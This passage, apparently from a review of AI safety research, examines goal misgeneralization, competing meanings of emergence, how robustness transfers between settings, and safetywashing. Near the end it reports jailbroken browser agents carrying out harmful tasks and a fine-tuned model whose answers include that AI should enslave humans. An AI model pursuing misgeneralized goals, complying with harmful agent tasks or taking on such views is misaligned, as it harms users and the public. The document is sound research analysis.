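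*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a simple video game. A character starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was in random places instead, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

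They call this *goal misgeneralization* because the agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In a *capability generalization* failure, the agent would instead die or get stuck. Either agent can miss the coin and score zero, so average reward doesn't distinguish the two failures.

One test for goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent is pursuing some goal, though perhaps not the intended one, or that it is following a fixed routine with no goal. If the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small grid world, the test correctly classified an agent that went to the goal's old position as goal-directed and an agent that got stuck as not goal-directed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

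It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. The agent in CoinRun has an "actor" that chooses its moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave the highest value to positions next to the wall, but the actor kept moving right, through the wall, all 114 times. So the actor seems to have learned "go right" and the critic "go to the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin".

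They argue that this failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. That seems right for very capable systems, although an incompetent program in charge of a power station could also do great harm. The evidence so far shows only that the failure can happen. Rohin Shah and colleagues give further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), but they say they designed many of them to show the failure, so we can't infer much from them about how common it is.

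The difference between average and worst case matters here too. Suppose the coin is on the right in 99 training levels out of 100 and somewhere else in the last one, with a reward of 10 for each coin. An agent that always runs right averages 9.9, so training that aims for a high average may produce this agent. An agent's *regret* on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it earns. This agent's regret is 0 on 99 levels and 10 on the last, the maximum possible, so training that minimises the largest regret would not produce it.

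*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training only approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods did better than ordinary averaging but didn't always find the minimax solution. The approach also needs at least one unusual level. If the coin is on the right in every level that training can produce, an agent that always runs right has no regret.

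Ordinary averaging may also do better in practice than the theorem's worst case. Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels.

### From objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues first released their paper in 2021 with "Objective Robustness" in the title. They called the problem "objective robustness failure", a term the safety researcher Evan Hubinger had used in 2020. When the paper appeared at ICML in 2022, its title and main term had changed to "goal misgeneralization", which Shah had proposed.

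Langosco and colleagues say they made the change to avoid having two terms for the same phenomenon and to prevent confusion with *reward misspecification*, which means writing down the wrong reward. The old name invites that confusion because "objective" can mean either the reward that designers set or the goal that the agent learns. In CoinRun, the designers' reward was correct, but the agent performed badly on it.

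Neither reason concerns readers who might take "robustness" to mean resistance to noise or attack. The change is therefore evidence that the word "objective" caused trouble, but little evidence that "robustness" did. Shah and colleagues still describe goal misgeneralization as a subset of robustness failures.

Older names for closely related ideas include "reward-result gap" and "inner alignment". Anyone looking for earlier work on agents that learn the wrong goal therefore has to search under both robustness and alignment, and might commit the jangle fallacy by mistaking the results for work on two separate problems.

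## Emergence as untrained, sudden or higher-level behaviour

How robust a model looks depends on whether one measures the average or the worst case. The choice of measure matters even more in the debate about emergence, because it can make an ability seem to appear suddenly. If a language model can add three-digit numbers, people might call this ability emergent because the network has organised itself to do something like column addition, because nobody trained the model to add, because smaller models can't add, or because the ability appeared suddenly at a size nobody had predicted. The fourth reason includes the third, but otherwise any one of these reasons can apply to a model when the others don't.

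### Order at a higher level

The first of these senses comes from physics and the study of complex systems. The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay "More Is Different" that large systems can have properties that nobody could predict even from exact knowledge of their parts.

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, hold that a system can show emergence only if it has a shorter, coarse-grained description that still predicts what it will do. *Coarse-graining* means replacing a great many microscopic quantities with a few large-scale ones. For example, a litre of air contains about $2.5\times10^{22}$ molecules, and tracking them individually would take six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. An engineer needs only the air's pressure, volume and temperature to predict what happens when a pump squeezes it.

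Emergence in this sense does not require a sudden change. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that at least some of them typically hold: adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation; the system goes through a rapid transition; it compresses information internally; it finds new building blocks for encoding regularities; or abilities gained on one task carry over to others. Only the second condition involves a sudden change.

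Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish *knowledge-out* from *knowledge-in* emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple parts. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, and nobody designed the atoms to do this. In knowledge-in emergence, systems such as organisms, economies and language models take in knowledge from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using an enormous amount of text, so order in the model's behaviour may simply reflect order in the text. The researchers therefore want evidence about the mechanism inside the model as well as about what it can do.

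By this standard, a benchmark score can't establish emergence, whether it jumps or rises smoothly. Krakauer and colleagues think that "learning", "inference" and "compression" adequately describe most of what papers on language models call emergent. They are more persuaded by work in preparation by Guth and Ménard on an image-recognition network, whose connection strengths changed from one statistical pattern to another at the model size where its error peaked. They acknowledge that science has no single accepted definition of emergence, so machine learning researchers who use the word differently are not breaking an agreed rule.

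### Abilities nobody trained for

The computational linguist Anna Rogers has collected the definitions of emergence in use, first with Sasha Luccioni in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2024) and later in her lecture slides, *Facts on LLMs* (2025). The slides list four definitions of an emergent property: one that appears as models get larger, one that appears sharply and unpredictably, one that a model learned from its training data, and one that a model has without being explicitly trained for it.

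The third and fourth are nearly opposites. Rogers's comment on the third is "can we just say 'machine learning'?" Some papers also use "emergence" for a skill that appears partway through training, which she suggests calling "training dynamics".

The fourth definition, which she takes from a 2021 report by Rishi Bommasani and others, is the one that makes emergence sound remarkable. She objects that nobody can show that a model has a property fitting this definition without examining its training data, which the companies that build the largest models mostly keep private. Even where the data are public, she says, researchers can spot obvious memorisation but have no other method for finding the text that supports an ability. In practice, she suggests, the definition becomes a property that a model has although its *developers don't know* whether they trained it for that. For example, ChatGPT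 can play some chess, but it may have learned to do so from the many chess games on the internet.

Whether GPT-3's ability to translate "apple" into French counts as emergent depends on what its training text lacked. Rogers asks whether we would call the ability emergent if the text had no word lists, no translated word lists, no parallel texts, or no French at all. The ability would be only mildly surprising if the text had no word lists, but astonishing if it had no French, since the model would have had no way to learn what French looks like.

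"Not explicitly trained for" can also refer to the training objective instead of the data. Jason Wei, who led the best-known paper on the subject, uses this sense in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, where he writes that the trainer of a language model specifies only next-word prediction. In that sense, nearly everything a language model does is emergent, including reciting a poem that appeared a thousand times in its training text. Reading Wei's claim as one about data makes it seem much stronger than it is.

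Rogers concluded in the abstract of a 2023 talk, *A sanity check on emergent properties*, that if emergence means generalising beyond the training data, nobody has established that language models have any emergent properties. This is a point about missing evidence, and it applies mainly to large models trained on text from the internet. In a small experiment, researchers can write the training data themselves and know exactly what it leaves out. In experiments discussed again below, some small models trained only on additions of up to 35 digits learned to add 40-digit numbers, which is a modest generalisation beyond the training data.

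"Emergent misalignment" is broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow task. The term also fits the untrained sense of emergence better than the others, since nobody trained for the broad behaviour.

### Absent in small models, present in large ones

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". This definition does not depend on training data, internal organisation or how abruptly the ability appears. The paper collects examples from earlier work, mostly plots of test performance against the amount of computation used in training. In many of them, the smaller models did no better than guessing and the largest did much better.

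| Ability | Model | Parameters at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Answering a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

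When GPT-3 did no better than chance on the test in the last row, its developers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded at a larger scale, without the architectural change they had suggested.

The model size at which an ability appears can vary. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's LaMDA with 137 billion did little better than guessing, a version of PaLM with 62 billion did better. Wei and colleagues think better training data may be part of the reason. Researchers first found that fine-tuning on instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but others soon got a similar effect with 11 billion.

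Calling an ability "present" also requires an accuracy cut-off. Krakauer and colleagues cite accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The table above puts the ability's appearance at 13 billion, where the model still got more than nine in ten sums wrong. A 50% cut-off would put it between 13 and 175 billion.

Wei and colleagues add that emergent abilities "thus" can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, but this doesn't follow from the definition. A child who can't reach a shelf at six and can at ten has gained an ability that could have been predicted from a growth chart. They also write of a "critical threshold" and compare the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing, so their paper contains both the plain definition and a stronger one. Later writers tend to merge the two. For example, *Agentic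 Large Language Models* (2026) credits them with the idea that emergent abilities "appear suddenly".

Unpredictability has changed meaning since Anderson's essay, where the question is whether someone who understands the parts could predict the whole. Wei and colleagues trace their general idea of emergence to that essay, but ask whether someone who has tested small models could predict how a large one behaves. The second kind of prediction can be possible without the first. For example, a physicist could extrapolate a smooth curve for a property that no theory of the parts explains.

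### Ten tokens in a row

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested the strongest sense of emergence, in which a model's outputs on specific tasks change sharply and unpredictably as scale increases. They suspected that the jump often comes from how researchers score the outputs, while the model itself improves smoothly.

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words or numbers. Suppose a task gives credit only if ten tokens are all correct. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets all ten right with probability $p^{10}$. The table shows four models of increasing size. The loss per token is $-\ln p$.

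| Model | Chance that a token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The models' accuracy on single tokens improves steadily, by less each time, but when whole answers are scored, model A can't do the task at all and model D usually can. The last step raises single-token accuracy only from 0.90 to 0.95 (second column), but it adds 25 percentage points to whole-answer accuracy (last column).

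The smooth columns also make the jump predictable. The loss roughly halves between B and C. Someone who had tested only the first three models could guess that it would halve again, to about 0.053. Since $p^{10} = e^{-10\times\text{loss}}$, they would forecast a 59% chance of a correct answer for model D, close to the actual 60%.

A small test set or a shortage of models can also exaggerate a jump. Model A gets about one answer in a thousand right, so on 100 questions it has a 91% chance of scoring zero and seeming unable to do the task. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their analysis, four sizes of GPT-3 were available, and the two largest had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Any improvement between those two sizes looks like a single jump.

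Multiple-choice tests produce jumps in scores differently, because a model gets full credit if it gives the right option the highest probability and none otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49 and 0.52. Their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The *Brier score*, which here is the squared gap between the probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26 and 0.23.

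Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for these effects in GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. As the models got larger, performance jumped when the researchers counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens had to change to correct each answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

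They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Wei had hand-labelled the results he considered emergent, and more than 92% of them used one of two all-or-nothing scores, exact match or multiple choice. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it doesn't account for how often BIG-Bench uses those two scores overall. As a more direct check, they took tasks on which LaMDA models showed a jump in multiple-choice grades and rescored the same outputs with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

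Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. Networks that compress and rebuild small pictures improved steadily with size. But when the researchers counted a picture as rebuilt only if its error fell below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

They add a warning about searching many results for surprises. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 families of models, so a few sharp curves could turn up by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, though those figures multiply to about 90,000.)

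### What the re-analysis refutes

These results count against emergence only in the fourth sense, and only for some tasks and scores. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 can add four-digit numbers and the 1.3-billion-parameter version can't do so reliably, so the ability is still emergent by Wei and colleagues' definition. The experiments also did not examine what was in the training data or whether the networks had organised themselves in a new way.

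Schaeffer and colleagues state that only some earlier claims of emergence appear to be mirages, and that nothing in their paper implies that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also allow that the best score depends on what people want. A ten-digit phone number with nine correct digits is useless, so for some purposes exact match is the right score and the jump in usefulness is real, even though the underlying progress was smooth.

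Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2022, when they noted that exact match can make small improvements look like emergence. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss improved even among small models that scored no better than chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because it did not let them predict the scale at which the score would rise sharply, and because jumps also occurred in classification tasks, where a model gives a single answer and there is no partial credit to lose. The Brier score addresses the second point by giving something like partial credit for a single choice. The first point still holds for many tasks, because researchers can know that the loss falls smoothly without knowing how low it must be for the score to rise.

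*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti and colleagues, makes a different objection. Even with the smoother score, the curves for two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition are irregular, and performance on some other tasks, such as questions on the periodic table and translation from the phonetic alphabet, remains discontinuous. The discontinuities matter more, because an irregular curve is to be expected with only a handful of model sizes and is not the same as a sudden leap.

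### Jumps that survive a smoother score

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues compared models saved partway through training. They compared them by *pre-training loss*, which measures how well a model predicts general text, instead of by size. On two multiple-choice exams, C-Eval and the 57-subject MMLU, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. This threshold appeared in accuracy and also in two smoother scores, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score.

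They then proposed a new definition, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), under which an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This accounts for PaLM with 62 billion parameters beating larger models, because a well-trained small model can have a lower loss than a poorly trained large one. But the definition leaves out suddenness, the subject of their experiment, as Wei and colleagues' definition does.

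Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models, and those of the same size differed only in their *random seed*, the number that sets a model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that had learned the skill and one of models that had not.

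Random variation between training runs can make a gradual improvement look like a jump. Suppose the chance that a training run succeeds is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% at four successive model sizes, and that a successful model scores 90 and a failed one 0. The average score rises gradually, from 9 to 36, 63 and 86. But someone who trains only one model of each size will probably see something like 0, 0, 90 and 90. With other random seeds, the curve could jump at a different size.

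The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous score based on the loss, which is evidence against the view that all-or-nothing scoring explains everything. The results also count against the idea that an ability appears at one particular model size. Even with two attention heads per layer (a head is a unit that computes one set of attention weights), some models learned the task, though most did not.

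Training large models from scratch many times would be extremely expensive, so for language the team reset part of Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, and retrained it with 80 different seeds. With 10% of MMLU questions in the training mix, runs of the half-billion-parameter model formed two clusters. One scored near zero because the model had not relearned how to answer in multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25%, the level of guessing, or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached at least about the level of guessing with every seed. The clusters differed mostly in whether the model could follow the format, so the result is weak evidence about how models acquire harder abilities.

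In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (June 2026), Baherwani, Chen and colleagues looked inside the networks of Pythia, a set of openly available language models with many saved copies from each training run. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, a model saw a string of digits, then the start of the same string again, and had to continue it. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied a lot between seeds.

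The probability that a model gave to the correct digit stayed very low, then rose sharply between two saved copies, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Probability is continuous, so the scoring did not create the jump. At the same point, several attention heads changed from spreading their weight almost evenly to focusing on particular earlier digits.

Baherwani and colleagues then copied the later model's attention patterns into the earlier one. Changing 16 heads recovered most of the ability, which is good evidence that the patterns were what the earlier model lacked. This result is also closer than any benchmark score to the evidence about mechanisms that Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although a list of 16 heads isn't much of a simplification.

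This is emergence during training, however, and the models are tiny. Baherwani and colleagues also mostly tested one example at a time, because the timing differs slightly between examples. A test that averages over thousands of examples and dozens of skills could still improve smoothly, with each skill appearing suddenly at a different time. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, because single skills may appear abruptly while broad measures of performance rise predictably.

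### Why an unannounced ability worries the AI safety community

The frameworks described earlier, such as Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, depend on developers noticing that a model is approaching a dangerous capability early enough to prepare. If capabilities can arrive without warning, a developer may train a model that needs protections nobody has built. Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic made a similar argument in 2022. Wei and colleagues mention "emergent risks", including inadvertent deception and harmful content. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge the same concern in their introduction.

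The arithmetic in the ten-token table also applies when a developer tests whether a model can break into a computer network, if the task takes ten steps. A model that completes each step with probability 0.5 will probably never succeed in 100 attempts, so the developer records no capability. The next model completes each step with probability 0.8 and gets in about 11 times out of 100. By Schaeffer and colleagues' account, this change is not sudden, but it still surprises the developer.

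A developer who had scored each step separately would have seen the first model manage about five of the ten and could have forecast the rest. The mirage result is useful for safety because developers can get a warning this way, but only if they know what the steps are, which they don't for an attack that nobody has thought of.

An ability that improves gradually can still come as a surprise if no one has tested for it. Wei and colleagues point out that nobody knows the full range of tasks a language model can do, because people have tested only some of them.

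Some readers have nevertheless taken the mirage result as an answer to the worry about larger, unpredictable models with emergent capabilities. In an article on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer says that we can "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". He adds that there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". That phrase belongs to the first sense of emergence, Anderson's, which his experiments did not address. The article makes a broader claim than the paper, which explicitly allows that language models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer did say "perhaps", and on a narrow reading he meant only that the jumps people had plotted were predictable. Quanta Magazine, covering the same work in February 2024, wrote that with a different measuring stick "emergence vanishes", but added that other scientists thought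 the notion had survived.

*Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) is a milder example. It summarises Ganguli and colleagues' argument that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly, then introduces Schaeffer and colleagues with "Conversely". The two groups do disagree about how often the underlying change is sharp, but a reader could accept both arguments, because the first is about whether developers will be ready and the second is about how to graph performance. The summary is only slightly misleading, since it says that only "some" emergent abilities disappear.

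The abstract of Rogers's 2023 talk combines a different pair of senses, danger and generalisation beyond the training data. She notes that people sometimes describe emergent properties as a threat to humanity, then argues that nobody has shown such generalisation in models. She doesn't claim that this settles the question of danger, and it wouldn't. A model that had learned to make a nerve agent from a chemistry text in its training data would have no emergent ability in her sense, but it could help a poisoner as much as one that had worked out the recipe for itself.

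## Experiments on whether progress in one sense carries over to another

Using one word for two properties does less harm if models that do well on one also do well on the other. Someone who mistakes a good score on corrupted inputs for resistance to attack will then still usually pick the right model.

Researchers can check in two ways whether progress in one sense carries over to another. They can test many existing models on both properties and see whether the scores correlate, or they can change one property of a model, for example by changing its training pictures, and see whether the other changes too. The two methods can give different answers. Taller schoolchildren know more words, because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but teaching a child new words doesn't make her taller. General ability plays the role of age in AI models, since more capable models tend to score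 better on nearly every test.

### Training on one kind of noise

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks from scratch to sort distorted pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. Guessing would score 6.25%. A network trained on only one kind of distortion beat human volunteers on that kind by a large margin. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. People can hardly tell the two apart, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing on uniform noise.

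Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on all but one of the distortions. The networks did well on the eight kinds they had seen but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored over 70%.

Training on uniform noise together with one other distortion seemed to help more widely. However, these networks trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100. A network trained only on uniform noise also improved with the longer training, so most of the gain may have come from the extra passes.

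Progress may not carry over even within one sense of "robustness". A model that gets better at handling salt-and-pepper noise may not get better at handling uniform noise, though both belong to corruption robustness. A good average score on 15 types of corruption is weak evidence that a model will handle a sixteenth.

Since then, developers have begun training image models on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that one such collection contains noisy, blurred and heavily compressed pictures. A model trained on it may do well on the standard corruption benchmark because it has seen similar pictures before. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller ones, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models matched or beat the best people, whereas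 in 2018 people had done better on most distortions. The two results are not fully comparable, because Li and colleagues deliberately included distortions that people find hard.

This suggests that broad training gives a model some general robustness that training on one kind of noise does not. But the 58 models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison can't show which of these matters. The older benchmarks also hid differences between models. Among nine models trained on the same web collection, the standard deviation of scores was about 27 points on the new distortions, but averaged about 10 points on other benchmarks of unfamiliar pictures.

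### From altered pictures to new ones

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions. They wanted to know whether robustness to *synthetic* shifts, which researchers create by altering pictures, predicts robustness to *natural* shifts, in which unaltered pictures come from a new source. One natural shift was ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to reproduce the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

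A more accurate model tends to do better on both the old pictures and the new ones, so Taori and colleagues first removed the effect of accuracy. For 78 models trained without any special effort at robustness, accuracy on the original test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2. They define a model's *effective robustness* as the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

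Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the old pictures, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the new ones, and $\beta$ gives the expected accuracy on the new pictures for an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the old ones. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the old pictures usually score 70% on the new ones, and those that score 90% usually score 82%. A model that scores 80% on the old pictures and 75% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of −6 points, although it is slightly more accurate on the new pictures.

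Among the models outside the ordinary group, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions, which accounts for about 6% of the variation, and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. If a developer already knew a model's ordinary accuracy, learning that it also withstood fog, noise or attacks barely improved a forecast of how it would handle new photographs.

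Some single corruptions predicted robustness to new collections of photographs better than the average over corruptions did. Models that coped well with changes in brightness or with Gaussian blur also tended to cope better with the new collections. But models trained on brightness changes or blur were not substantially more robust to those collections, so the correlation probably comes from a third factor that affects both kinds of robustness.

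The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5 for a model trained with 300 million extra pictures. Another network trained on the same pictures showed no gain in effective robustness.

Models trained to resist attacks did show effective robustness on one kind of natural shift. Taori and colleagues took groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people and scored each model on its worst frame. On one such dataset, attack-trained models exceeded their predicted accuracy by 6.7 points on average. The training may have helped because this test resembles an attack, in that the changes are small and only the worst one counts. But the training also lowered accuracy in general. For one common network design, the attack-trained versions were on average 8.5 points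 less accurate on the worst frames than versions without this training.

The training worked better on pictures of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. One attack-trained model's accuracy was 22.7 points above the prediction and 5.7 points above that of the same model without the training.

### Training against attacks

More recent work has tested *adversarial training*, which means training a model on pictures altered to fool it. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) compared 55 ImageNet models. For a given network design, adversarial training made models more resistant to attacks but worse on most of the datasets of pictures unlike those in the training data. Adversarially trained models rely more on the shapes of objects, as people do, but Liu and colleagues found that what they learn this way carries over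 poorly to real-world changes.

They also explain why two earlier benchmarks disagreed about whether Transformers, the kind of network behind chatbots, resist attacks better than the older convolutional networks. The benchmarks allowed attacks of different sizes, and only one found an advantage for Transformers. Two papers can therefore use the same definition of adversarial robustness and reach opposite conclusions if they set $\varepsilon$ differently.

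*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) analyzes when adversarial training should help with a distribution shift and when it should hurt. The analysis covers data with a *spurious* feature, one that accompanies the right answer in most training examples but doesn't determine it. For example, in a dataset of land birds and water birds, most land birds appear against a background of land. A classifier that relies on the background will misclassify a duck in a forest.

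In a simplified version of their setting, the bird moves one measurement by 1 towards the right answer. The background moves another measurement by 1, but towards the right answer in only 75% of the photographs. Averaged over the photographs, the background's signal is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, half as strong as the bird's. An attacker then shifts every measurement by 0.25 towards the wrong answer, which reduces the signals to 0.75 for the bird and 0.25 for the background. The background's signal is now a third as strong as the bird's, so a classifier trained on the altered pictures relies on the background less.

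If the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, the signals start at 1 and 0.9 and end at 0.75 and 0.65. The ratio falls only from 0.90 to 0.87, so the attack does little to reduce the classifier's reliance on the background. In that case, Wang and colleagues find that the training helps only if the bird is easier to recognise than the background. Otherwise it can make the classifier rely on the background more. Their analysis covers linear classifiers trained on artificial data, with attacks that limit the largest change to any single value, so it explains how both outcomes are possible but not how common each is in practice.

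*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) seems to show the opposite. It fine-tuned 40 image models to resist one type of attack and tested them on clean pictures, three types of attack and common corruptions. The rank correlation between pairs of these conditions averaged 0.795, so a model that did well in one condition usually did well in the others. The average was 0.85 for large models and 0.61 for small ones.

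There are three reasons not to read much into this. First, the average includes clean accuracy and doesn't adjust for it. If three models scored 60%, 70% and 80% on clean pictures, and each lost 20 points to blur and 40 to attacks, their scores under blur and under attack would have a correlation of 1, even though none was more robust in the sense of losing less accuracy. Second, all the models had adversarial training, so the study can't show what that training did for resistance to corruptions. Third, the average ignores the sign of each correlation, so a strong conflict between two kinds of robustness would count as much as strong agreement.

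Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained models to resist attacks on several types of picture and tested them on a type they had never seen. The resistance carried over, though not in proportion to how similar the new pictures looked to the training pictures. This is reassuring for someone worried about attacks on a model used in a new hospital, but it doesn't mean that the model will recognise the new hospital's pictures better than an ordinary model would.

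Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, fine-tuned a standard network on photographs, half of them overlaid with a geometric pattern. The network improved on patterns with a different structure but not on patterns in new colours.

They also tested 36 models against six categories of "attack" and found that the attacks succeeded about 13 points less often for each tenfold increase in model size. But the six categories include random disturbances, the standard corruption benchmark and a collection of paintings and cartoons. Treating this result as evidence about worst-case attacks would be an example of the jingle fallacy, and the paper's title makes that mistake more likely.

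### Safety scores and general ability

The problem that Taori and colleagues identified with accuracy also affects tests of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined each language model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. Then they checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it across dozens of models.

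Scores on some safety benchmarks closely followed general capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and for TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. It was similar for MT-Bench, which grades the general quality of a chatbot's answers and which researchers often use to measure alignment. Scores on tests for social bias, *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear) and unethical conduct in text-based games did not improve in the same way. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. So a larger model can look safer on one benchmark and less safe on another, in both cases because it knows more.

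The results for calibration also depended on the measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, which improves with accuracy as well as calibration, correlated very strongly with capability, but a measure of only the gap between confidence and accuracy hardly correlated with it.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and they want researchers to prefer benchmarks that don't improve with capability alone. This is sensible advice for deciding which research to fund, since developers will pursue capability anyway. But a benchmark that tracks capability can still be related to harm. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses, which is a gain in safety under the broad definition. The correlations also come from finished models, and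 developers may have given the more capable ones more safety training, so they don't show what would happen if a developer made one model larger and changed nothing else.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken as Browser Agents*, gave models harmful requests in chat and while operating a web browser. Models that refused in chat often complied in the browser. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 98 out of 100 harmful tasks, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested models on harmful tasks that require several tools in turn, and found that leading models of the time carried out many of them even when nobody tried to get around their training.

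Differences in ability can't explain the gap between chat and browser, because the underlying model is the same. The experiment doesn't identify the cause, since an agent also receives long instructions about its tools and reads web pages, and either might weaken its refusals. The models are also old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. OpenAI tests "Agentic Safe Completions" separately, which suggests it doesn't assume that good behavior in chat will carry over to agents.

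### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-controlled experiments concern alignment. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

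They also trained three comparison models:

- One learned from secure code and did not become misaligned.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but the user in each example explained that it was for a class on computer security. This model hardly ever gave misaligned answers, so the flawed code alone wasn't the cause.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests. It accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

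The last comparison separates content safety from alignment. The insecure-code model would have ranked as the better of the two on a test of refusals but as the worse on the questions about ruling the world.

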